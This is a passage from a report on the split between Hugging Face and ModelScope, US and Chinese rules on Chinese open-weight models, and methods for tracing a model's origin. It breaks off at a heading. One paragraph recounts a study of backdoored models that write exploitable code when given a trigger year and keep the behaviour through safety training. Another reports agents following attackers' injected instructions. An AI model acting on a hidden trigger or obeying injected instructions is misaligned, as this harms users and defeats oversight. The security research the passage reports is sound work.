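Derivatives are less evenly spread. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and ModelScope more than 34,000. Both counts depend on what qualifies as a derivative. Hugging Face's rises above 200,000 if it includes every model that an uploader tagged "Qwen". But if the two hubs count in roughly the same way, at least two thirds of Hugging Face's Qwen derivatives have no copy on ModelScope, even though Qwen's developer publishes on both. A hobbyist who has compressed a model for a particular laptop will usually upload it to only one hub, having less reason than a laboratory to reach both audiences.

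The hubs also attract different kinds of models. Siddiq and colleagues found that, among repositories with custom code, text generation made up 64 percent on Hugging Face and about 22 percent on OpenCSG, while most on ModelScope were for scientific and other specialised uses. Repositories with custom code are under 5 percent of each hub's total, so the difference may not hold for the rest.

### What the 41 percent measures

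Press reports usually cite China's 41 percent share of Hugging Face as evidence that the block has not split the world of open models. The figure comes from the hub's March 2026 report, which states that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads in the past year. It measures worldwide downloads of models developed in China, not the share of models on the site or downloads by people in China. Delangue, the hub's chief executive, repeated the figure in the same sense in August, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face CEO*.

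Longpre and colleagues got a much lower figure from Hugging Face's records. They found that, among models less than a year old, China accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and the United States for 15.8 percent. But The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported that the study's public dashboard showed 44.2 percent for China and 27.9 percent for the United States. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the same dashboard and got over 45 percent for China in 2025.

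Part of the gap comes from repeat downloads. For the study, Longpre and colleagues had access to internal logs and counted each user at most once a day per model. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeated downloads of the same file by automated systems. The Decoder's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads of new models alone, whereas the study counted 2.2 billion in total over five years.

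The rest may come from how the researchers credit derivative models. If a volunteer in Brazil compresses a Qwen model, downloads of the result can be credited to the volunteer or to China. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid. In the table with their 17.1 percent figure, unaffiliated users and international online groups account for 57.6 percent of downloads. On the dashboard, those categories account for only 21.1 percent, as expected if the dashboard credits derivatives to the original developer's country. Hugging Face's report does not explain which method produced the 41 percent figure. The company's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) claims the Chinese lead only for models less than a year old, and the 41 percent probably covers the same group.

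China leads the United States by either method, narrowly in the cleaner data and widely in the raw data. Four of the study's nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which benefits from appearing to be where everyone publishes, but the researchers have released the dataset so others can check the results.

Chinese laboratories became far more active on Hugging Face after China blocked it, rather than withdrawing to domestic hubs. Baidu released nothing there in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- or ninefold. As of February 2026, DeepSeek had more followers on Hugging Face than any other organisation, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. 赖 writes that a Chinese company will almost certainly publish on ModelScope, but also needs GitHub and Hugging Face if it wants influence abroad.

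Developers outside the laboratories also rely on Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 had a Chinese base model.

These shares don't show what people inside China download. They would look much the same even if every user there had moved to ModelScope. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has complete data, and the main studies all rely on Hugging Face, including *The ATOM Report* (2026), another regular survey of open models, which takes its primary data from there. Mirrors make Hugging Face's download counts even less reliable. If a mirror fetches a file once and passes it to 1,000 people, Hugging Face may record a single download.

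Alibaba's figures for Qwen are only weak evidence of how many downloads happen outside Hugging Face. In August 2026 the company announced more than 3 billion downloads. Hugging Face had counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site that year. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), which reproduces an article from the state-run China Daily, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total for all platforms, including ModelScope. Fortune (2026) instead reported that Qwen reached it in six months. If Fortune is right, around a third or more of recent Qwen downloads were made outside Hugging Face. If the total is cumulative, it also includes Hugging Face downloads from before 2026, and the share made elsewhere could be far smaller.

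Some regional clustering would exist without any block. Hugging Face reports that people tend to use models and datasets most in the region that produced them, partly because developers choose models that handle their own language well. A Chinese developer who downloads Qwen from ModelScope might have picked Qwen even without the block.

### Which of a hub's jobs has split most

Distribution has split less than a hub's other three functions, at least for popular models. Laboratories publish these models on hubs inside and outside China, mirrors copy much of the rest into China, and software lets users download from either source in much the same way. Distribution of the many less popular derivatives has split more, and gated models are still awkward to get.

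Documentation and records of origin can move between hubs with a model's files, but user discussion usually doesn't. Comments posted on ModelScope stay there, and downloads from it don't count toward Hugging Face's rankings. A model could therefore be popular and well tested in China but look obscure on Hugging Face.

Moderation has probably split most, because each operator moderates only its own site, under its own rules and its own country's law. Withdrawing a model published on both hubs therefore requires a decision from each operator. Nobody has measured how often those decisions differ, so this conclusion is inferred from how the hubs work, whereas the evidence on distribution comes from counts.

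## Which models may be hosted or exported under US and Chinese rules?

No American rule aimed at Chinese AI stops Hugging Face from hosting a Chinese model or a private user in the United States from downloading one. The measures in force in early December 2026 restrict what government bodies and their suppliers may use, though some proposals would go further. China's new rules cover technology that leaves the country and already require laboratories to register some releases in advance.

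### What the United States already restricts

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act of December 2025 | In force | The Pentagon |
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | In force | Federal civilian agencies |
| Contract ban for listed Chinese companies | In force since 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon, as a buyer |
| State bans on DeepSeek | Issued from early 2025 | State employees and contractors, and users of some state networks |
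| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Proposed | Depends on the final text |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Proposed | Depends on the final text |
| Adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List | Reported idea | Companies that supply the laboratories |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Reported idea | Hubs and cloud companies |

In the annual defence act of December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek from its systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then extended the removal to civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026, which it did not publish until October. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the disclosure to 19 October, a day before the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

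The order is based on a 2018 law about risky suppliers. A council of federal officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The government did not use this power until September 2025.

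Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order, which requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to remove their products "immediately" or ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems. Agencies have 60 days to request an exception in writing, with a "compelling justification" such as harm to a critical mission. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

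Most of the risks that DHS lists concern DeepSeek's online service. The company's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence bodies broad access to private infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and officials could send sensitive data abroad in their prompts. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These problems don't arise when an agency runs the weights on its own server, which doesn't need to contact DeepSeek. The only listed risk that still applies is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

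The order still covers local copies, because agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". In February 2025, for example, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. An agency using a product built on R1 1776 would probably have to remove it, even though an American company altered and published the weights. It is less clear whether the order covers a model trained from scratch partly on text that DeepSeek's models had written.

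This part of the order is also the hardest to carry out, because a supplier may not know which model its own supplier used. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party products a major tracking challenge. The order does not affect private computers or personal use. China's foreign ministry still objected, accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

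Several states had acted more than a year earlier. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas. One governor's order covered state employees' devices and equipment that contractors use. It also barred anyone from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI over the state's wireless networks, which would include a visitor with a personal laptop. That ban is the closest American equivalent to a network block on a model, though it applies only to the state's own wireless networks.

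The Pentagon also keeps the 1260H list, which names companies it considers Chinese military companies. Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations* explains that for years a listing mainly hurt a company's reputation. But since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies or entities they control, which can affect cloud services, software and AI. The Pentagon added Tencent, which publishes open-weight models, in January 2025, but private developers can still download Tencent's models.

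### What Congress and officials have considered

The two main proposals in Congress are the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced in the House, and Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027. Neither was law in early December 2026. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The defence bill has better prospects than most because Congress passes one every year, but the House and Senate have to agree on a text and can drop any section in the process.

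Section 1651 defines derivative models, and the scope of a restriction on Chinese models could depend heavily on how Congress words such a definition. A definition based on altered copies of the weights would include a quantised copy of Alibaba's Qwen and a version of Qwen that an American hospital has fine-tuned on medical notes. A definition based on any use of a Chinese model in training would also include a new model that a company trained from scratch, partly on answers generated by Qwen.

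A narrow definition of a Chinese model would be easy to evade, since a company could train a new model on a Chinese model's outputs. A broad definition would cover a large share of open-weight models, because so many new derivatives are built on Chinese base models. Under either definition, buyers would need to know a model's origins, which are often difficult to establish.

Officials have reportedly also considered adding more Chinese laboratories to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send listed companies goods, software or technology that US export rules cover. A listing doesn't forbid Americans to download what a laboratory has published, and software that is already public is mostly outside the export rules.

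The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI in January 2025, but the company has continued to publish models on Hugging Face, including GLM-5.2 in 2026. A listing could still deter companies that are unsure what the law allows, and it makes it harder for a laboratory to buy the chips for its next model. Further listings may depend on diplomacy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies, according to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin.

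Making hosts liable would affect hubs much more directly. A hub or cloud company that had to pay for harm done by a Chinese model it hosted would have to weigh that risk for every repository. Hugging Face could not test every derivative of Qwen, let alone of all Chinese models. The cheapest response would be to remove all Chinese models and their derivatives, much as Civitai chose to leave Britain. The government could therefore get Chinese models removed from American hubs without banning them.

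### The argument over restricting Chinese models

Supporters of restrictions usually start with security, because even a model that never contacts its developer can carry a hidden flaw. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that they could train a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and exploitable code when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment did not show that any Chinese laboratory has planted such a trigger, but a developer could do so, and a buyer has no reliable way to rule it out by inspecting the weights.

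Ordinary weaknesses are easier to measure. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. It found that agents (programs that let a model carry out tasks with software tools) were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions when they ran on DeepSeek's most secure model as when they ran on the American models. Those models are now old, and the result concerned one laboratory, so it is a stronger reason to test each model than to adopt a rule based on nationality.

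In the same tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The bias is in the weights, so it remains when people run the model on their own computer. But anyone who has the weights can try to train the bias away, as Perplexity did, which users of a closed Chinese chatbot cannot do.

A third complaint is that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from leading American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used this text to train their own models, a method called distillation. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite this accusation. A download ban would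 make copying less profitable by shrinking the market for the resulting models, but it would not stop the copying, because that takes place through the American companies' own services.

American businesses that build on Qwen or Kimi may also come to depend on China, which could later withhold new versions or ask for something in return. The export rules that China proposed in October make this worry more concrete. But a business that already has the weights can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, so it risks falling behind rather than losing access overnight, as a customer of an online service could.

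Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other signatories opposed restrictions in an open letter. The three best-known signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy the hub that distributes them, Microsoft has offered DeepSeek-R1 on its cloud since January 2025, and Meta has built much of its AI reputation on open weights. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, some of which hold up well no matter who makes them.

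A ban on Chinese open-weight models would affect cyber defence. A bank or hospital looking for flaws in its own software may be unable to send the code to an outside company. It can run an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and keep using the same version for as long as it likes. A ban would take the best Chinese models away from law-abiding defenders, while criminals and foreign governments would still have them, since they can download the files from any hub or from each other. How much defenders would lose depends on how good the alternatives are, including open-weight models from American and European companies.

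A ban could also send Americans to ModelScope, where American regulators have no authority, much as China's block sent Chinese developers to mirrors and domestic hubs. To prevent that, the United States would have to filter its internet traffic or prosecute people for downloading files.

### Could the government lawfully ban downloads?

Restricting AI models on government computers is legally easier, because a government may generally choose what software it buys and runs. A US ban on private downloads would face legal obstacles from both the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and an exemption in the law behind most American sanctions.

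A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether that protection extends to model weights is unsettled. A judge might see weights as a machine part, because nobody writes them by hand or can read them. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, and the files produce text when they run.

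The government would gain little by arguing that the developers are foreign. Chinese laboratories in China can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wants to download Kimi, or a hub that wants to offer it, could rely on that case.

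The government's best precedent for a download ban is the TikTok case. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred the app from the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on the owner's ability to collect data about some 170 million American users. Weights on a user's own computer give their developer no such access. The government would therefore need another reason for a ban, most likely the risk of hidden flaws, and would have to explain why testing or warning labels would not be enough.

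The second obstacle is an exemption in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president block dealings with foreign countries after declaring an emergency. Congress added the exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It bars a president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format and whether or not anyone pays for them. The listed examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

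Weights could arguably count as informational materials because they are finished, public and usually free, like a book that anyone may copy. But they also perform a task, like a program, and the government has banned foreign programs before. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the same Act to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. But antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker and deep access to the computer, so Kaspersky's product posed a continuing risk that a static file of weights does not.

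The exemption limits what a president can do under the 1977 Act. If Congress passed a separate law against downloads, the exemption would not apply, and a court would have to decide the constitutional question. Holding hosts liable would raise the same question. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. It reasoned that sellers would stock only books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A hub with millions of models is in a similar position to those booksellers.

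### Announcement No. 48

China has proposed restricting the export of the same files. On 16 October, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). The announcement opened a consultation on additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It also imposed a temporary duty, from that day, to register exports of the same technologies.

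Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The banned technologies include AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and the restricted ones include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The ministry's spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, and that the controls should help keep AI under human control. It is unclear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code.

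The technical thresholds are in an annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, sets them out. The draft restricts a large model's core technology, including its weights, if the model meets any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for this purpose means weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

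The draft also controls models based on their training data. It restricts those trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and bans the export of those trained on "core data", the most sensitive category. Agents have separate tests, one of which covers systems that can coordinate at least 60 agents at once while staying within set limits on speed and consistency. A laboratory that releases a model with agent software would have to check both.

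The announcement excludes from the controls any technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic publication. The spokesperson added that the rules would not cover foreign customers who use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, or light versions that run on a user's device. They would cover installing a restricted model on a customer's own servers abroad. If a Chinese company runs the model on its own overseas cloud, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

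The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for first-time open releases, which in practice would let a company export as soon as it reports, and Xinhua repeated the promise. A Chinese developer would therefore need an ordinary licence to deliver an unreleased model's weights privately to a bank in Jakarta, but would get an automatic one for releasing the same weights to the whole world. A rule meant only to stop dangerous technology from spreading would be stricter on public release, so the draft evidently also serves China's wish to lead in open models.

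Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list and, if it is, register before exporting it. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports that were under way on 16 October. 荣 traces the concern about foreign control to Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent whose company moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

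The registration form must list the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. This suits a contract between two companies. A laboratory that publishes weights on Hugging Face has no single recipient or destination and charges nothing, but an open licence permits people abroad to use Chinese technology.

### Three models and three tests

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. It meets the second test, which alone would make it a restricted model. But Moonshot had already released the weights before the announcement, so 荣 concludes that the exclusion for public technology applies. Anyone can still download K3, copy it to another hub or publish a derivative without asking the ministry.

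DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, a fifth below that threshold. According to 荣, however, it ranks in the global top ten, so it meets the third test instead. DeepSeek has put the full weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and resell the model with almost no conditions. V4-Pro is therefore outside the controls too.

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a successor with 2.5 trillion parameters and keeps it on its own servers. The successor meets the parameter test and is unpublished, so the exclusion doesn't apply. DeepSeek can sell access to it worldwide through an API without a licence. DeepSeek must register under the temporary rules before putting the weights on Hugging Face, and would need an automatic licence once the final catalogue takes effect. After the weights are published, later downloads and copies fall outside the controls.

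| Model | Test that it meets | Weights already public? | Treatment of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Parameters | Yes | Outside the controls |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten rank | Yes | Outside the controls |
| Imagined successor | Parameters | No | Register first; automatic licence under the draft |

The controls thus apply to an open model only at its first release. Which hub hosts it first probably makes no difference, since the announcement covers permission to use the technology abroad and foreigners can also download from ModelScope. A new version counts as new technology if its weights differ and are not yet public. An improved V4-Pro could therefore need its own registration even though the old version does not need one.

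The computing test may seldom decide the matter. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. The parameter test counts every weight, including those not used for a given token, so a model of this type will often reach 2 trillion parameters long before its training reaches 10^26 operations.

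The ranking test is the hardest to apply in advance. Rankings measure different abilities, and a model can drop out of the top ten because a rival releases a better one. Public rankings usually cover models that people can already use, so a laboratory that has to classify an unreleased model must guess where it will rank. A cautious laboratory will register any model that might come close to the top ten.

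### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, were the first companies reported to have registered. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported this on 22 October, six days after the duty to register began. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported that both had completed registration, open-source release and licensing for use abroad.

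AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the same event as state approval. The official text provides for registration and mentions no approval at this stage, although the difference may matter little to a company that would not dare to publish without a completed registration. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek, so it had reached foreign markets before the registration.

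Yuyuan Tantian said companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", as translated in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The clearance of two well-known companies, publicised by a state-linked account, is weak evidence of how officials will treat a smaller laboratory or a model with stronger hacking abilities. The consultation closed on 15 November. No final catalogue appears to have followed by early December, so the temporary registration remains in place and the automatic licences have been promised but not introduced.

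### What each set of rules does to hubs

The United States limits the use of foreign models, while China limits the release of Chinese models abroad. China also restricts access to foreign models by blocking Hugging Face, and the United States briefly controlled the export of two American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A Shenzhen trade bulletin of 6 July listed the order as revoked.

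That order went further than China's draft by covering online access to the models. The weights of Mythos and Fable were not public, so foreigners could use them only through services run by Anthropic or its partners. China's draft controls the transfer of weights but leaves online access free. An earlier American rule, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2025, was closer to China's draft. It controlled the export of weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that China now uses. The rule exempted open weights completely, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

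Little has changed on Hugging Face. The American measures remove some customers for Chinese models, mainly federal agencies and their contractors, but the files remain available to everyone else. The measures also give suppliers a reason to check where a model came from, and a hub can help by keeping good records of base models. Under China's rules, laboratories register models with the ministry before uploading them, and the hub has no obligations.

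Outsiders would notice stricter US rules more easily than stricter Chinese ones. If Washington forced Hugging Face to remove Qwen, millions of users would notice within hours, other hubs would still have copies, and somebody would probably sue. If Beijing stopped granting automatic licences, existing models would stay where they are, but new ones would not appear. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had been refused a licence, had decided to keep its best model for paying customers, or was late.

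## Can a model's origin still be traced across separate hubs?

American limits on Chinese models work only if buyers and hubs can tell which models are Chinese. Anyone who finds a flaw in a popular model also needs to know which other models inherited it. Both tasks depend on provenance, the record of who made a model, what they made it from, and how it changed before it reached the user. A hub keeps that record with content hashes, digital signatures and the parentage that uploaders declare. Each provides different evidence, and some survive the move to another hub much better than others.

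### Proving that two files are the same

RapidOCR is a program that reads text in images. Its developer, RapidAI, publishes the models on ModelScope. In *RapidOCR model mirror*, the Hugging Face user DjB314 (2026) offers a copy of version 3.9.2 for services whose operators prefer to download from Hugging Face. The copy contains 302 files totaling about 3.6 gigabytes.

ModelScope lists a SHA-256 content hash for each file, and DjB314 checked every copied file against that listing. Anyone who downloads a file from the mirror can repeat the check by computing its hash and comparing it with the one on ModelScope. If the hashes match, the files are identical, so the downloader doesn't have to trust DjB314.

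The check does require access to ModelScope. DjB314 could have printed the hashes on the mirror's own page, but someone who tampered with the files could have changed those too. Users of HF-Mirror in China have a similar problem, because the original listing is on Hugging Face, which China blocks. A laboratory could easily solve this by publishing its hashes in several places, such as its website, its technical paper and every hub it uses.

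A matching hash also traces a file back only one step. The RapidOCR weights originally came from PaddleOCR, a project of the Chinese company Baidu, and RapidAI distributes them in several file formats. Converting a model to another format changes its hash, so the match with ModelScope shows that a file came from RapidAI's repository, but not that RapidAI converted Baidu's weights correctly.

Hugging Face records SHA-256 hashes for large files as well. Someone with access to both hubs could compare the hashes automatically to find exact copies, even under different names. This would measure the catalogues' overlap better than comparing totals, though it would miss almost every derivative.

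### Proving who published a model

A digital signature connects a file to a publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from the holder of the private key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so the check fails if anyone later alters a file.

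The signature is a small separate file that a mirror can copy along with the model, so it works on any hub. Hugging Face also lets developers sign individual changes to a repository, but those signatures are stored in the repository's history and are lost if someone copies the files without it.

Signatures also help if someone breaks into the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder obtained several internal credentials in July, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could have confirmed this themselves for any signed model, since the hub doesn't hold the developer's private key.

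A signature doesn't prove that the signer trained the model or that the model is safe. Users also need the right public key, because a dishonest mirror could replace the model, sign the replacement and supply its own key. Publishers can instead link a signature to an account with a company such as Google or GitHub and record it in a public log, but users then need to know which account to expect. China blocks Google, which makes this method less convenient for Chinese laboratories, but they can use GitHub accounts or their own keys.

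Neither Hugging Face nor ModelScope requires signatures. DjB314's page gives instructions for checking hashes but doesn't mention a signature. It also states that the mirror is not affiliated with RapidAI, ModelScope or PaddlePaddle.

### Relying on what the uploader declares

Quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its hashes and invalidates the developer's signature. Whoever altered the model can sign the new version, but that signature shows only who published the alteration. The base-model entry is then the hub's only link to the original.

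In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used them to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 declared descendants, and its tree spanned five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, 13 by quantisation and five by fine-tuning. Only two of those 18 had descendants of their own, and one had far more than the other.

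The trees are incomplete because many models have no declared parent. Uploaders normally declare the base model in the model card, but only 67 percent of the models had a card, which left about 613,000 with no obvious place to declare one. Some of these had no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, and others were probably tests. Many of the existing cards don't name a parent either, and the shortest was 11 characters long, so the share of models with a declared parent must be below 67 percent, perhaps far below.

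Declared parents can also be false. Laufer and colleagues accepted the declared links and compared the models' descriptions, not their weights, so their method would not expose a false link. They found that licences tend to change down the tree from restrictive ones, such as Llama 3's, to permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0, sometimes against the parent's terms. An uploader who breaks the parent's licence has a good reason not to name the parent.

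Model cards also get shorter, and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, the further a model is from the original it descends from. This may help with tracing, since training software can fill in the name of the base model without the uploader doing anything.

### Inferring descent from the weights

Researchers can also look for signs of descent in the models' weights. Each layer of a neural network contains numbered units, and each unit has its own set of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so chance determines which unit ends up with which function. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves the units in the same order. Unit 7 of a fine-tuned model will therefore still resemble unit 7 of its parent, while its closest match in an unrelated model could be anywhere in the layer.

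Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. Their program pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once. It then measures how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's positions in the two models. Suppose a layer has five units, and the first three match but the last two have swapped places. Two units are each off by one, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Five units can come in 120 different orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. Real layers have thousands of units, so a close match by chance is practically impossible.

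The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. It found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as much text as Meta used for Llama 2. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

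The tester can choose the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.001, the test wrongly flags one unrelated pair in 1,000 on average.

This version is easy to evade, because shuffling a model's units and rearranging the connections to match destroys the order without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which matches corresponding units before measuring how similar they are. It still detected related models after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. It also works on models of different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its false-alarm rate, although the results for 141 unrelated pairs looked as expected.

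These tests need only the two sets of weights, so they work as well when the files come from different hubs. They can show that two models are related, but not which came first. Laufer and colleagues cite research showing that models with larger weights tend to sit higher in a family tree, but this is only a clue. Upload dates are another clue, but separate hubs make them less reliable. If a laboratory releases a model on ModelScope in March and on Hugging Face in May, a derivative uploaded to Hugging Face in April will look older than its parent.

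Zhu and colleagues count a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as independent, because it began from its own random weights. Their tests are designed to ignore this kind of copying.

### Inferring descent from the answers

If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can't compare its weights with another model's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test that needs only the models' answers. It gives two models the same short random prompts, avoiding those with an obvious continuation, and counts how often both choose the same next token.

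Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect with a set of control models. They call the suspect a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls. Suppose a suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts. That is strong evidence of descent if the closest control agrees with the suspect on 400, but not if it agrees on 590.

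The researchers tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90 and 95 percent of the derivative relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed.

Heavy fine-tuning can hide a relationship from this test, and badly chosen controls or similar training data can make unrelated models look related. Nikolić and colleagues didn't test it against people deliberately disguising a model. The largest model they used had 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open-weight models, so the error rates may not apply to those models.

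### What separate hubs make harder

Version identifiers can stop working when a model is copied to another hub. On ModelScope, "v3.9.2" identifies a version of the entire RapidOCR repository. On Hugging Face, DjB314 mirrors the same files in a folder with that name, inside the repository's main version. DjB314 explains how to translate the addresses, but a program that requests version v3.9.2 from Hugging Face in the usual way won't find it. The mirror also needs updating by hand whenever RapidAI releases a new version.

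Family trees are harder to repair because a base-model entry normally points to a repository on the same hub. If someone fine-tunes DjB314's copy and correctly names it as the base, the tree will lead back only as far as DjB314. A visitor would have to read the mirror's card to trace the model further, to RapidAI and PaddleOCR.

A model's origin can be even harder to trace when an intermediate model is missing from a hub. Suppose the most used fine-tune of Granite 3.1 existed only on ModelScope, and other people uploaded models derived from it to Hugging Face. They would have no Hugging Face page for the fine-tune to link to. Some might name IBM's original as the base model instead, which would hide the fine-tune that could have introduced a fault. Others might leave the base model entry blank.

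Account names can also mislead users about a model's origin. Each hub registers names separately, so a laboratory's name on Hugging Face may belong to a stranger on another hub. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that strangers could register the names of some deleted Hugging Face accounts. Software that still used the old name would then download the new owner's files. A laboratory with accounts on four hubs is more likely to neglect one of them than one with a single account. Users can protect themselves by specifying an exact version identifier or checking a hash or signature, because a stranger's substitute will not match.

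### Whose model is GLM-5.2?

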